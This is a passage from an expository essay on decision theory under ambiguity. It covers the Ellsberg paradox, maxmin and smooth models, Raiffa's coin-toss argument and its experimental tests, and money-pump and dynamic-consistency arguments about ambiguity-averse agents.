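Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet against red than against black. Let R, B and W be the probabilities of drawing red, black and white. The first preference implies that R > B. The second implies that B + W > R + W, and therefore that B > R, so red would have to be both more and less likely than black.

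Assigning different utilities to the prizes can't remove this contradiction, because every bet has the same two prizes. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is white, so anyone who prefers to bet on red should also prefer to bet against black. People who choose otherwise can answer that the white balls matter, because adding white to black turns an unknown chance of winning into a known one. Allais similarly thought that a million on most tickets made a million on the rest worth more.

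### Risk, pessimism and having no preference

Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for a quality of a person's information about how likely events are. Ambiguity is high when the evidence is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. For an American who has never heard of cricket, a bet on which team will win a match is ambiguous, but a bet on which team will bat first involves no ambiguity if a coin toss decides it.

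Ambiguity aversion isn't risk aversion. Both urns pay $100 or nothing, so a person who dislikes risk still has no reason to care about anything except the chance of winning. Many people nevertheless feel that the unknown urn is riskier. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that this is a mistake if we measure risk by variance, the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. Suppose a bet pays $1 with an unknown probability P, whose average value is μ. The variance of the payoff is the average variance for each value of P, plus the variance that comes from not knowing P:

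E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P) = (μ − E[P²]) + (E[P²] − μ²) = μ(1 − μ).

The terms that depend on the uncertainty about P cancel out. If P is certainly 0.5, the variance is 0.25. If P is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the variance is 0.16 for either value, and not knowing which is correct adds 0.09, so the total is again 0.25.

Whelan suggests that some apparent ambiguity aversion comes from getting this wrong. The mistake is natural, because uncertainty about an average does increase the variance of many other quantities, including the number of wins in a series of bets. If someone draws twice from the urn with P at 0.2 or 0.8, replacing the ball, the variance of the number of wins is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. A person who pictures many draws is right to see more risk, but Ellsberg offered only one draw. Whelan's argument assumes that people can average over the possible values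 of P, and some defenders of ambiguity aversion deny that people have any basis for doing so.

A pessimist might avoid the unknown urn because they suspect the experimenter of filling it with the colour they won't choose. This suspicion is a belief about the odds, and letting them choose the colour once the urn is sealed should remove it. Ellsberg had in mind a cautious person who doesn't expect the worst. This person may think red and black equally likely, but has little confidence in that estimate and wants some protection in case it is wrong.

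These people do prefer the known urn. Someone who simply can't compare known odds with unknown ones might draw from either urn, but has no reason to insist on the known one. Ellsberg found that many people still bet on red from the known urn when it held 49 red balls and 51 black ones. They would accept slightly worse odds to know them, but would switch urns if the odds got bad enough.

### Maxmin expected utility and its rivals

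A person with too little information to settle on one probability might consider several. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed this idea into a theory, which they published in 1989. The agent has a set C of probability assignments, calculates an act's expected utility under each of them, and values the act at the lowest result:

V(f) = min Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), where the minimum is over every P in C.

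For the three-colour urn, let winning $100 have a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0. The set might include every possible split of the black and white balls, or only those the agent takes seriously.

| Bet | Value if black is between 0 and ⅔ | Value if black is between ¼ and 5/12 |
|---|---|---|
| On red | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| On black | 0 | ¼ |
| Against red | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Against black | ⅓ | 7/12 |

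With either set, the agent bets on red rather than black, and against red rather than against black. The agent values each bet by its worst case, which is few black balls for a bet on black and many for a bet against black. The two valuations therefore use different probabilities of black, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

Valuing an act only by its worst case may seem too cautious, since it ignores the agent's best estimate of the probabilities. Ellsberg proposed a weighted average of the act's worst-case value and its expected utility under the best estimate, with more weight on the latter the more confident the agent is in that estimate. If the best estimate is one third for each colour and has a weight of ¾, the bets have the values in the last column. A more confident agent behaves like someone with a smaller set of probabilities, and a fully confident one maximizes expected utility.

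Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the independence axiom only for mixtures with an act that gives the same thing in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. For instance, mixing a bet on red with a bet on black in the unknown urn gives a 50% chance of winning whichever color is drawn. Under full independence, the agent could not prefer this mixture to either bet. But Howard Raiffa used a similar mixture, made with a coin toss, to argue against ambiguity aversion.

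Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, lets the agent use a single measure of likelihood in which the weights of separate events don't have to add up to the weight of their combination. Black and white might each have a weight of ¼, while "black or white" has a weight of ⅔. As in Buchak's formula, the agent adds up improvements, but each is multiplied by the weight of the event that the result is at least that good. This rule, called Choquet expected utility, gives the same values as maxmin for some weights, but in general the two theories differ.

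In the smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed, the agent assigns a probability μ(π) to each possible set of odds π. The value of an act is

V(f) = Σ μ(π) · φ(expected utility of f under π), summed over the possible odds.

Suppose the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 20 or 80 red balls, and φ is the square root. A bet on red from the known urn is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. The same bet on the unknown urn is worth ½√0.2 + ½√0.8, or about 0.67, so the agent prefers the known urn. The spread of μ describes how ambiguous the situation is, and the curvature of φ describes how averse the agent is to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximizes expected utility.

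An ambiguity-averse person can therefore depart from expected utility in their beliefs or in how they value bets. A maxmin agent may have no single probability for black. An agent in the smooth model can get a single probability by averaging over the possible odds, but doesn't value a bet by that average alone. Both can choose the same Ellsberg bets, so the choices don't reveal which kind of agent made them, and a good defence of one kind may not apply to the other.

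### Ellsberg's colleagues reconsider

Ellsberg asked colleagues to reconsider their choices in light of Savage's axioms. Some, including Samuelson and the economist Gerard Debreu, said they would obey them. Others, such as the economist Jacob Marschak, cheerfully violated them. Raiffa felt drawn to the usual choices but guilty about them. Several people who had felt committed to the axioms were dismayed to find that they still wanted to violate the sure-thing principle. Savage was one of them when Ellsberg last tested him, although he had changed his answer to Allais's problem.

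These people understood the axioms better than almost anyone, so confusion probably doesn't explain their answers. But Ellsberg asked them informally about imaginary bets and didn't report a count. His report is good evidence that some experts can endorse ambiguity aversion on reflection, but weak evidence about how many people would.

Ellsberg also imagined a defender of the axioms objecting that the best estimate already takes the bad possibilities into account, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious person answers that they would trust the estimate when betting pennies. But when the stakes are high and the estimate rests on little evidence, they want an act whose expected value doesn't depend much on which of the reasonable probabilities is correct.

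That aim is intelligible, but it protects a bet's expected value and not its result. A bet on red still loses two times in three, and knowing those odds doesn't change the payoff. Ellsberg admitted that the case for such caution was not uniquely compelling and that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had given him doubts, but he thought the arguments against it were no more compelling.

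### Whether thin evidence justifies a precise probability

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend people who decline to assign a probability. They imagine a public lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". You have never heard either word, and for all you know they refer to enzymes or ancient grammar. Savage's theory requires you to have a probability that all cydophines are abordites. A probability of 72.3% would be consistent with the axioms, but you have no grounds for it, and adopting it would mean pretending to know something you don't.

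The axioms require only consistency. A person who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them, and no evidence will change their mind, because updating can't raise a probability of zero. Gilboa and colleagues infer that rationality also requires beliefs to fit the evidence. They favour a stricter standard, under which people should hold only the beliefs that evidence and reasoning support.

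This standard can conflict with Savage's axioms. Suppose a health official must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates. The axioms require probabilities that the official can't justify. The official could follow common practice, which gives up completeness, or choose the option with the better worst case, which gives up the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues think that neither approach is perfectly rational, and nor is inventing probabilities, so the official can only look for the least bad compromise.

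Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent has a probability for every uncertain event, reply that the official has to choose whether to give the vaccine. Giving it makes sense only if it is likely enough to prevent more deaths than it causes, so the official is betting on the rates even if no one writes them down. The economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, similarly thought that someone who didn't know the proportions of colours in an urn would have to act as if the colours were equally likely.

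The Bayesian can't show from the need to act alone that a person must assign black a single probability. Betting on red fits a belief that black has a chance below one third, and betting against red fits a belief that it has a chance above one third. Having to make both choices doesn't force the person to use the same probability each time. The sure-thing principle would require that, but it is the principle in dispute.

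Bayesians can also answer the charge that their probabilities are arbitrary. Someone with no more reason to expect black than white can treat them as equally likely, which gives black a probability of one third. Pawitan and Lee reach the same figure for Ellsberg's original urn, which had 30 red balls and 60 others, by treating every number of black balls from 0 to 60 as equally likely, so that the average is 30 out of 90. In an experiment by Binmore and colleagues, this principle of insufficient reason predicted people's choices better than ambiguity aversion did.

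We can't use symmetry to assign probabilities when it is unclear which possibilities to treat as equally likely. We might give "all cydophines are abordites" a probability of 50%, because it is either true or false, or 25%, because Gilboa and colleagues list three other ways the two classes could be related. The Bayesian reply is strong for the urn, where black and white are obviously symmetric. It is much weaker for the vaccine, or for a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. The urn is therefore a poor example for the argument from thin evidence, even though it made ambiguity aversion famous.

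The argument also creates a difficulty for maxmin, because someone has to decide which probabilities belong in the set. In the urn, the facts limit the probability of black to between 0 and ⅔, but the health official has no such limits. A narrow range of death rates may be as hard to justify as a single number. If the official includes every possible rate, the worst case is disastrous with or without the vaccine, and the rule gives no guidance.

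Gilboa and colleagues add that the sure-thing principle has less force in the two-urn problem than in the three-colour one. Applying it to two urns requires states that specify the colour that would be drawn from each. There are four such states, which allow 16 bets, but only four are on offer. The argument that the principle is violated depends on the event that the two balls have different colours, and the chooser draws from only one urn, so will never find out whether that event occurred. In the three-colour problem, the states are the colours, and the chooser sees the ball. Many real decisions are more like the two-urn problem, since someone who starts one business never learns how a different one would have done.

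### Disliking uncertainty about the chances

The symmetry argument doesn't answer someone who agrees that black has a probability of one third and still prefers to bet on red. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that others can exploit such people. They give the example of a patient who will die at once unless the procedure they choose cures them. An established procedure has exactly a 50% chance of working. Exactly one of two new procedures would work, but nobody knows which. The patient may be 50% confident in each new procedure and still prefer the established one. A critic will ask what the patient gains, since the chance of survival is the same either way.

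The philosopher Richard Bradley answers that chances have value in themselves, an idea he and Stefánsson also use to explain the mother's coin toss. A new procedure either will work or won't, so a patient who picks one has a chance of success of either 0 or 100%, without knowing which. If going from 0 to 50% is worth more to the patient than going from 50% to 100%, a definite 50% is better than an even gamble between 0 and 100%. On this account, ambiguity-averse people dislike uncertainty about the chances themselves.

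Bradley's agent has ordinary probabilities, including probabilities for what the chances are, and maximizes expected utility over outcomes that include those chances. The calculation can have the same form as the smooth model's, with φ giving the value of a chance. This agent has to defend caring about a chance of survival apart from whether they survive, but doesn't have to argue that precise probabilities are unjustified, so the cydophines example doesn't help their case.

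The mother could defend caring about chances because giving her son a chance recognized his claim to the treat. Giving the patient a 50% chance of a cure recognizes nobody's claim, and the chance is no use to them if the procedure fails. It is also unclear whether the overall cure rate or the patient's own chance should count. The established procedure may cure half of all patients because of differences in their bodies that settle the result in advance. This patient's own chance would then already be 0 or 100%, just as with the new procedures. Anyone who still prefers the established procedure must care about having good statistics rather than about the chances themselves.

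## Raiffa's randomization argument

In 1961 Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that people who prefer the known urn can get known odds from the unknown one by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on.

The argument is clearest with the urns from an experiment in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024). The known urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, each either green or yellow, in proportions that aren't disclosed. A person can bet on white, green or yellow, and wins if a ball of that colour comes out of its urn. At least one of green and yellow must have a chance of 50% or more, so an expected utility maximizer never bets on white, though many people do.

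Raiffa's argument against them has five premises:

1. The person can toss a fair coin, planning to bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails.
2. They will place whichever bet the coin selects.
3. Whatever the unknown urn holds, this plan wins with a chance of 50%.
4. A plan that wins with a chance of 50% whatever the urn holds is as good as a known 50% chance.
5. A 50% chance of the prize is better than a 49% chance.

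It follows that they shouldn't bet on white. The third premise is simple arithmetic. If a fraction g of the balls are green, the plan's chance of winning is ½g + ½(1 − g), which equals ½ whatever g is. Nobody who wants the prize will dispute the fifth premise. A critic therefore has to deny that the person has a coin, that they will keep to its result, or that the plan is as good as a known chance.

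### Finding a coin and keeping to it

Ellsberg pointed out in a footnote that people could not use a coin to choose the colour in his questions, since each question fixed the colour and let them choose only the urn. Raiffa had run his student experiments under different conditions, and Ellsberg accepted that a coin might change people's choices if they could pick both the colour and the urn.

This reply defends the answers to Ellsberg's own questions, and it also applies to many decisions outside the laboratory. Tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow cancels the unknown odds because green wins exactly when yellow loses. A firm thinking of entering an unfamiliar market usually can't also bet on the market's failure, so it can't cancel the unknown odds this way. But the reply doesn't help anyone who is free to choose between green and yellow. If they have no coin, they can look at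 a clock and bet on green if the second hand shows an even number and on yellow if it shows an odd one.

Keeping to the result of the toss is harder. Suppose a maxmin agent, who values each bet by its worst case, thinks that between 30 and 70 of the balls are green. They then value a bet on either colour at a 30% chance of winning, a bet on white at 49%, and the toss at 50%. If the coin lands heads, they hold a bet on green, which they value at only 30%, and they can still switch to white or toss again. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that such a person may keep tossing and end up betting on white. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, adds that even a slight preference for one colour might make someone ignore a coin that selects the other.

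The mother who tossed a coin for the treat could refuse a second toss because the first had already given her son his chance. The bettor has no similar reason to value a past toss, so they need either the resolve to carry out the plan or somebody to enforce it, such as a friend who tosses the coin and places the bet. The objection therefore excuses people who bet on white because they can't commit to acting on the toss, but not people who turn down a binding toss.

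### Whether the order of coin and ball matters

The plan can end in four ways:

| | Heads, so the bet is on green | Tails, so the bet is on yellow |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is green | Win | Lose |
| The ball is yellow | Lose | Win |

Raiffa reads the table by rows, where the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. One can also read it by columns, where the person has, once the coin has landed, a bet on one colour from the unknown urn with an unknown chance of winning. Saito considers both readings legitimate, and finds the second more natural if the coin toss comes before the draw.

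Saito's theory gives the row reading a weight of δ and the column reading a weight of 1 − δ, where δ measures how strongly the agent believes that the toss removes the uncertainty. The maxmin agent in the example would value the toss at 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ). They would prefer it to a 49% chance only if δ were above 0.95, so a small doubt that the toss removes the uncertainty would lead them back to white.

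Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that an early toss can even do harm. In their example, someone who knows nothing about the weather in Athens or Beijing can bet on either city reaching 20 °C. If they toss a coin to pick the city, their bet is still ambiguous, and they now have two unfamiliar climates to think about instead of one. Akita and Nakamura accept that a toss after the weather is settled does provide a hedge. Their example doesn't fully match the urn, where green and yellow depend on the same ball, so the toss adds no second unknown.

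The column reading is hard to defend if the balls are already in the urn. To value the plan at 30%, the agent must assume that the urn holds few green balls if the coin lands heads and few yellow ones if tails. But no single urn is bad for both bets, and the coin can't change what the urn contains. The assumption would make sense if an opponent filled the urn after seeing the coin. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li 2021) explains that theories like Saito's can treat nature as an opponent of this kind, and that a toss then helps only if nature has already moved. Someone who doesn't believe in such an opponent has little reason to care whether the coin or the ball comes first.

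### Why ambiguity-averse people should want the coin

Raiffa's argument shows at most that people who can commit to following a coin toss shouldn't bet on white, not that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. The maxmin agent values each colour at 30% and the toss at 50%, so they should be willing to pay for the coin. Someone who maximizes expected utility would pay nothing for it, since tossing can't do better than betting on the likelier colour. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion already allows an agent to prefer the toss to either colour.

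The argument does limit how much ambiguity aversion can matter. In 2017 Kuzmics used a theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald to extend the argument to every decision problem. If an agent can randomize and stick to the outcome, any choice that the standard theories of ambiguity aversion permit is one that some expected utility maximizer could make. The agent can choose this way and still dislike unknown odds. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) gives an application in which a party drawing up a contract can exploit the other side's ambiguity aversion by leaving the terms ambiguous, but loses this power completely if the other side can randomize over its actions.

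So the theories predict that ambiguity-averse people will want to randomize their choices by flipping a coin. But in an experiment that Dominiak and Schnedler published in 2011, only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse subjects liked to randomize. Baillon and colleagues object that the experiment paid subjects for every decision, which already gave them a hedge.

### What people do when someone explains the hedge

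Raiffa thought that people who break Savage's axioms may need more practice in following them. Savage never published an analysis of Ellsberg's problem. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia 2021), Savage seems to have sided with Raiffa, but even in private letters he never denied being one of the deliberate violators of the axioms Ellsberg had described.

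Kuzmics and colleagues tested how explanation affects less expert people. Each of 364 students in California made one choice, with a $10 prize. Some could choose only white, green or yellow. Others had a fourth option, in which a fellow student tossed a coin after the balls were drawn and the experimenters placed the bet it selected. This option answers all the objections to Raiffa's premises, because it supplies the coin, enforces its result and has the toss follow the draw.

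Before choosing, some students watched one or both of two short videos. The ball video goes through the table by rows and shows that the coin wins half the time whichever ball is drawn. The coin video goes through it by columns and shows that the chance of winning is unknown whichever way the coin lands. Both mention that white has a 49% chance of winning, and neither recommends a bet. Students without the coin option first saw a video that suggested tossing an imaginary coin.

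| Videos | Bet on white, no coin option | Bet on white, coin option offered | Took the coin option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% of 58 | 37% of 54 | 26% |
| Ball video | 27% of 44 | 29% of 48 | 67% |
| Coin video | – | 41% of 44 | 41% |
| Both | 58% of 60 | 23% of 56 | 55% |

Kuzmics and colleagues draw two conclusions. The first is that many people who choose between Ellsberg's urns don't fully understand the choice. The videos contain no new facts about the prizes or the balls, so they could change choices only by changing how people understood the problem. The evidence is strong where the coin was on offer, since the ball video raised the share who took the coin from 26% to 67%. Some students may have taken that video as a hint. But the group that saw both videos heard each side in similar language, and 55% still took the coin.

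The second conclusion is that explanation moves people toward the theories of ambiguity aversion. Under those theories, a bet on white is permissible when there is no binding coin, and the videos together raised the rate of such bets in that case from 45% to 58%. The bet is impermissible under the same theories when the coin is available, and in that case the rate fell from 37% to 23%. Under expected utility theory the bet is impermissible in both cases, so that theory can't explain the rise.

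This conclusion is less secure, partly because the groups were small. If the videos had no effect, a difference as large as the one between 45% and 58% would turn up about 14% of the time. The fall from 37% to 23% is only slightly stronger evidence. The clearest result is the gap between 58% and 23% among students who saw both videos, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. When Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang registered the experiment reported in *Choices in ambiguous settings* (2018), they planned to look at whether a real coin worked differently from an imaginary one, but they decided to test this particular contrast only after seeing the data.

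The results also differed by video. Without the coin option, bets on white were less common with the ball video alone, at 27% instead of 45%. They rose to 58% only among students who also saw the coin video. That video accurately describes each side of the coin but leaves out that the two unknown chances average 50%. Some students may have reasoned well from it, since an imaginary coin flip doesn't commit anyone to a bet, but others may have missed the averaging. In a questionnaire, 17% of students in the groups without the coin option said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% in the groups that had it. Each student chose only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone kept or changed a preference. It is weak evidence that people endorse ambiguity aversion on reflection, though it counts against Raiffa's hope that drill would lead them to accept Savage's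 axioms.

None of the theories explains the 23% who still bet on white after both videos with the coin on offer. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) found more behaviour of this kind in a related experiment, reported in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*. They told 27 subjects that they would see two sample draws from the unknown urn, and asked them to decide in advance how to bet after each possible result. A sample of green then yellow is as likely as one of yellow then green, so the order of a mixed sample works as a fair coin. After a mixed sample, anyone who bets on the colour drawn first has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn holds. Yet 17 of the 27 chose white for both mixed samples, and 15 of those said they would also have chosen white without any samples. So people may choose white in Ellsberg's problem for some reason other than the attitude that maxmin and similar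 theories describe. But nobody had explained this hedge to the subjects, and they may have overlooked it.

### Hedging through the method of payment

Experimenters often ask a subject several questions and then pay for one of them, picked at random. This random pick can have the same effect as Raiffa's coin. Suppose the subject chooses the unknown urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on blue. If a die then determines which bet counts, the subject has an even chance of winning, whatever colour is drawn.

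Baillon and colleagues tested whether people use this hedge, with 434 subjects and two bags of poker chips. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown bag, so choosing the known bag meant accepting a prize 20 cents smaller to avoid the unknown odds. When subjects picked a colour and made one choice, 50% took the known bag. When they made a choice for each colour and a die roll determined which choice counted, only 25% to 29% took the known bag both times. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices into a single plan, while the rest considered each choice separately.

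Some of the fall may simply reflect noise in people's choices. With two choices, someone who mostly prefers the known bag drops out of the count if they pick the other bag once on a whim, and about three in ten subjects chose different bags for the two colours. Baillon and colleagues rule out purely random answers, which would have made all four combinations equally common, but a smaller amount of noise is still possible.

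Rolling the die before the subjects chose, rather than after the chips were drawn, made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected it to reduce hedging. The column reading of Raiffa's table therefore doesn't seem to describe how most of these people think. In a smaller follow-up, which the pandemic cut short, the experimenters sometimes filled the unknown bag only after the subjects had chosen. If people had been mentally tossing coins and believed that nature moves last, more of them should have chosen the known bag in those cases, but they didn't. Ambiguity-averse people seem to use a hedge that an experimenter builds into the task, but not to create one themselves.

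Experiments that pay participants for one of their choices, picked at random, may therefore understate how common ambiguity aversion is. Asking for only one choice avoids this problem, which is why Kuzmics and colleagues designed their experiment that way.

### Tossing a coin for other reasons

A person who takes the coin may not want a hedge. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) had 218 students in Toronto bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. The students could bet on either shape or randomize between them with any odds, and they randomized in 63% of rounds.

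To find out why, the researchers also asked how each bet compared with known chances of winning the same prize. A student could name a single chance that was as good as the bet, or a range of chances over which they would rather toss a coin to choose between the bet and the known chance. Someone who is indifferent between the shapes would name exactly 50% for each bet, while someone who likes hedging could name a range, within limits.

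Suppose a student would rather have an equal mixture of the left bet and a known 55% chance than the 55% chance alone, and feels the same about the right bet. If they like hedging, an equal mixture of those two mixtures should be at least as good to them as the 55% chance. Half of the time, that mixture gives them left or right at even odds, which is a 50% chance of winning, and the other half it gives them the 55% chance. They would be accepting a 52.5% chance of the prize when they could have had 55%. A liking for hedging can't explain these answers, and Halevy and colleagues take them as a sign that the student can't rank the options.

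Among the rounds in which students randomized, 32% fit indifference, 38% fit a wish to hedge and 30% fit neither. Some of that 30% could be mistakes, but students who did well on a quiz about the rules gave inconsistent answers nearly as often as the rest. Students picked the larger of two squares about as accurately as the larger of two rectangles with the same areas as the squares. But they called the squares an even bet 50% of the time and the rectangles only 18% of the time, and their answers about the rectangles more often fit no complete ranking. Comparing rectangles means weighing two side lengths against each other, and people who find that hard may randomize because they don't know what they prefer.

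Students in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues could have taken the coin for different reasons. An expected utility maximizer who thinks green and yellow equally likely is happy to toss a coin to choose between them, and so is someone who can't compare them. The 55% who took the coin after both videos did what Raiffa recommends, but we can't tell from their choice how many of them were averse to ambiguity.

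## Money pumps and the cost of changing one's mind

In 1968, Raiffa also published an argument against the Allais choices. He split the problem into two stages, so that people learn something before they choose. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes it with an urn of coloured balls, but Allais's 100 tickets work just as well. At 8:55 a person announces a plan. At 9:00 someone draws a ticket and tells the person only whether its number is 89 or lower. If it is, the person gets a fixed prize and has nothing to decide. Otherwise, they choose at 9:05 between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

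| | Plan to take the sure million | Plan to take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed prize is $1 million | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
| The fixed prize is nothing | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |

Raiffa asked whether the choice at 9:05 should depend on the fixed prize, which is by then out of reach, and whether the plan announced at 8:55 should differ from the choice at 9:05. Anyone who answers no to both can't prefer Gambles 1 and 4.

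At 9:05 the options are the same whatever the fixed prize was. Someone who looks only forward judges them as if the problem had started there, so they choose the same way in both versions. If they have Allais preferences, they announced a different plan for each version, so they will break one of the plans. Savage found that he would keep the sure sum, so he would break the plan for Gamble 4. An agent who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 would break the plan for Gamble 1, because at 9:05 they value the risk at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the sure million at 1.

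Breaking a plan can cost money. Suppose that at 8:55 someone offers this agent a guaranteed $995,000 in place of the version with the $1 million fixed prize. The agent expects to take the risk at 9:05, so declining the offer is worth only as much as Gamble 2, which is 0.9901. If utility rises evenly with money up to a million, the $995,000 is worth 0.995, and the agent accepts it. But the agent could have had $1 million, whichever ticket came up, by declining the offer and taking the sure million at 9:05. The agent has given up $5,000 for nothing, which makes this a money pump.

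### Hammond's route to expected utility

The economist Peter Hammond published a general argument of this kind in 1988 and revised it in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). He considers a rule that specifies which moves are acceptable at every point of a decision tree, a diagram whose branches represent choices and chance events. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain-language summary that Hammond approved. The main premises are these:

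- The rule covers every finite tree and always accepts at least one move.
- At any point in a tree, the rule accepts the same moves as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- If two trees make the same consequences achievable, the rule leads to the same consequences in both, however the trees arrange the choices and chance events.

The second premise requires the agent to consider only what can still happen. The third means, among other things, that it makes no difference whether the agent chooses before or after a chance event, which is how dynamic consistency enters the argument.

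To derive independence, suppose an agent prefers A to B. In one tree, the agent receives C with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses between A and B. By the second premise the agent chooses A, so the tree yields pA + (1−p)C. In another tree, the agent chooses at the start between pA + (1−p)C and pB + (1−p)C. The same two lotteries are achievable in both trees, so by the third premise the agent must choose pA + (1−p)C here too, as independence requires. Similar trees yield the sure-thing principle and a complete, transitive ranking. If small changes in the odds also never cause sudden changes in what is acceptable, the agent maximizes expected utility.

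Hammond contrasts this approach with Gilboa's test of whether people regret breaking an axiom. He asks instead whether they end up with consequences they could have predicted they would regret, like Savage's car buyer with the radio. The agent who settled for $995,000 is a similar case. But Hammond counts everything that ought to affect a decision as part of its consequences, including regret and past costs, so his argument is subject to the dispute over how finely to describe outcomes.

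The premises may also be no easier to accept than independence itself. Siniscalchi points out in *Two out of three ain't bad* that, for choices under uncertainty, looking only forward and dynamic consistency are together equivalent to the sure-thing principle plus Savage's rule for updating preferences. Someone who rejects the principle therefore has to reject one of the two. Machina gives up looking only forward because he thinks a risk already borne still counts. Others accept that their preferences will change and try to plan around the change. Hammond's argument is useful because critics of independence have to say which of these responses they would choose, and each has drawbacks.

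### Naive and sophisticated agents

Economists studied changes of mind before they applied the idea to gambles. In a 1976 example of Hammond's, a person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but would rather never start than become an addict. Once they have started, they will prefer to continue. A naive agent ignores this change and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated agent foresees it and never starts.

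Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, apply the distinction to ambiguity aversion. Their example uses the urn of 10 red balls and 20 others, each black or white. A contract pays $100 if the ball drawn is white. If it isn't, the holder learns this and then bets on red or black for the same prize. The agent in the example is a maxmin agent who considers every split of black and white balls possible and whose utility is linear in money.

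| | Contract with a bet on red | Contract with a bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Value before any news | $33.33 | $66.67 |
| Value after learning that the ball isn't white | $33.33 | $0 |

Before the news, black is the better plan because black and white balls together are certain to make up two thirds of the urn. Learning that the ball isn't white removes this advantage. After the agent updates each probability assignment separately, the chance of red ranges from ⅓ to 1 and the chance of black from 0 to ⅔. Red has the better worst case, so the agent switches to red.

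A naive agent loses money by switching. Suppose they own a bet against black, which pays $100 on red or white and is worth $33.33 to them. They pay $1 to exchange it for the contract, planning to bet on black. When they learn that the ball isn't white, they bet on red instead. The contract now pays the same as the bet they gave up, so they have lost $1 whatever the ball's colour.

A sophisticated agent avoids that trade but may refuse free information. Suppose they already hold the contract and can name their colour either before or after hearing whether the ball is white. Naming black now is worth $66.67. If they wait, they will name red, which is worth only $33.33 by their present preferences, so they would pay up to $33.33 not to hear the news. With the narrower range of ¼ to 5/12 for the chance of black, they would still switch, but would pay at most $8.33 to avoid the news. An expected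 utility maximizer would pay nothing, because the news wouldn't change their bet.

### Whether refusing information is embarrassing

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept Gilboa's test but want people to take it after seeing what their preferences lead to over time. They think a statistician who refused to look at data would be embarrassed, and so would the agent who pays not to hear the news. Siniscalchi replies that the agent avoids the news because waiting for it means giving up the chance to fix the bet on black in advance, not because they dislike information. If the agent could hear the news and still be bound to black, they would have no reason to avoid it.

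His version of the example separates the two effects. Suppose the agent can bet only on black or on "red or white". Without news, the better bet is "red or white", worth $33.33. Now suppose the agent will hear whether the ball is white and can commit to a plan beforehand. The agent would plan to bet on "red or white" if it is white and on black if it isn't. This plan loses only if the ball is red, so it is worth $66.67, which makes the news worth $33.33. An agent who can't commit will choose "red or white" in both cases, so the news is worth nothing.

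Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the appeal to commitment. They see nothing embarrassing in a smoker who throws away cigarettes, because argument doesn't remove a craving. But people construct a way of handling uncertainty to help them decide, they argue, and can change it if they dislike the results. Siniscalchi answers that decision theorists should let people reconsider first and then study the preferences they keep. On this view, if someone has kept preferences knowing that they conflict over time, a critic who objects to the conflict is only expressing a taste for consistency.

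Siniscalchi is right that "aversion to information" misdescribes the agent, and his reply shows that ambiguity-averse people can plan coherently. But the agent still pays for protection against their own later choice, and the reply doesn't establish that people would keep such preferences after seeing this cost. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect that people sophisticated enough to foresee the conflict would not keep them. Neither side tests this prediction about what people do on reflection.

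They also criticize a theory by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, in which agents keep to their plans by adjusting how they update their beliefs. Suppose the contract pays on white only if the holder has paid a fee beforehand. At a fee of $30, the maxmin agent pays and plans to bet on black. At $40, the agent doesn't pay and plans to bet on red. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't white, any fee paid is lost and the remaining bets are the same in both cases, but the agent still chooses a different colour in each. To Al-Najjar and Weinstein, this looks like the sunk-cost fallacy. Siniscalchi answers that the fee matters only because it determines which plan was best, and that the theory is meant to make agents follow their earlier plans. But he also has doubts about the theory, because an agent can treat the same news as ambiguous in one decision tree and unambiguous in another.

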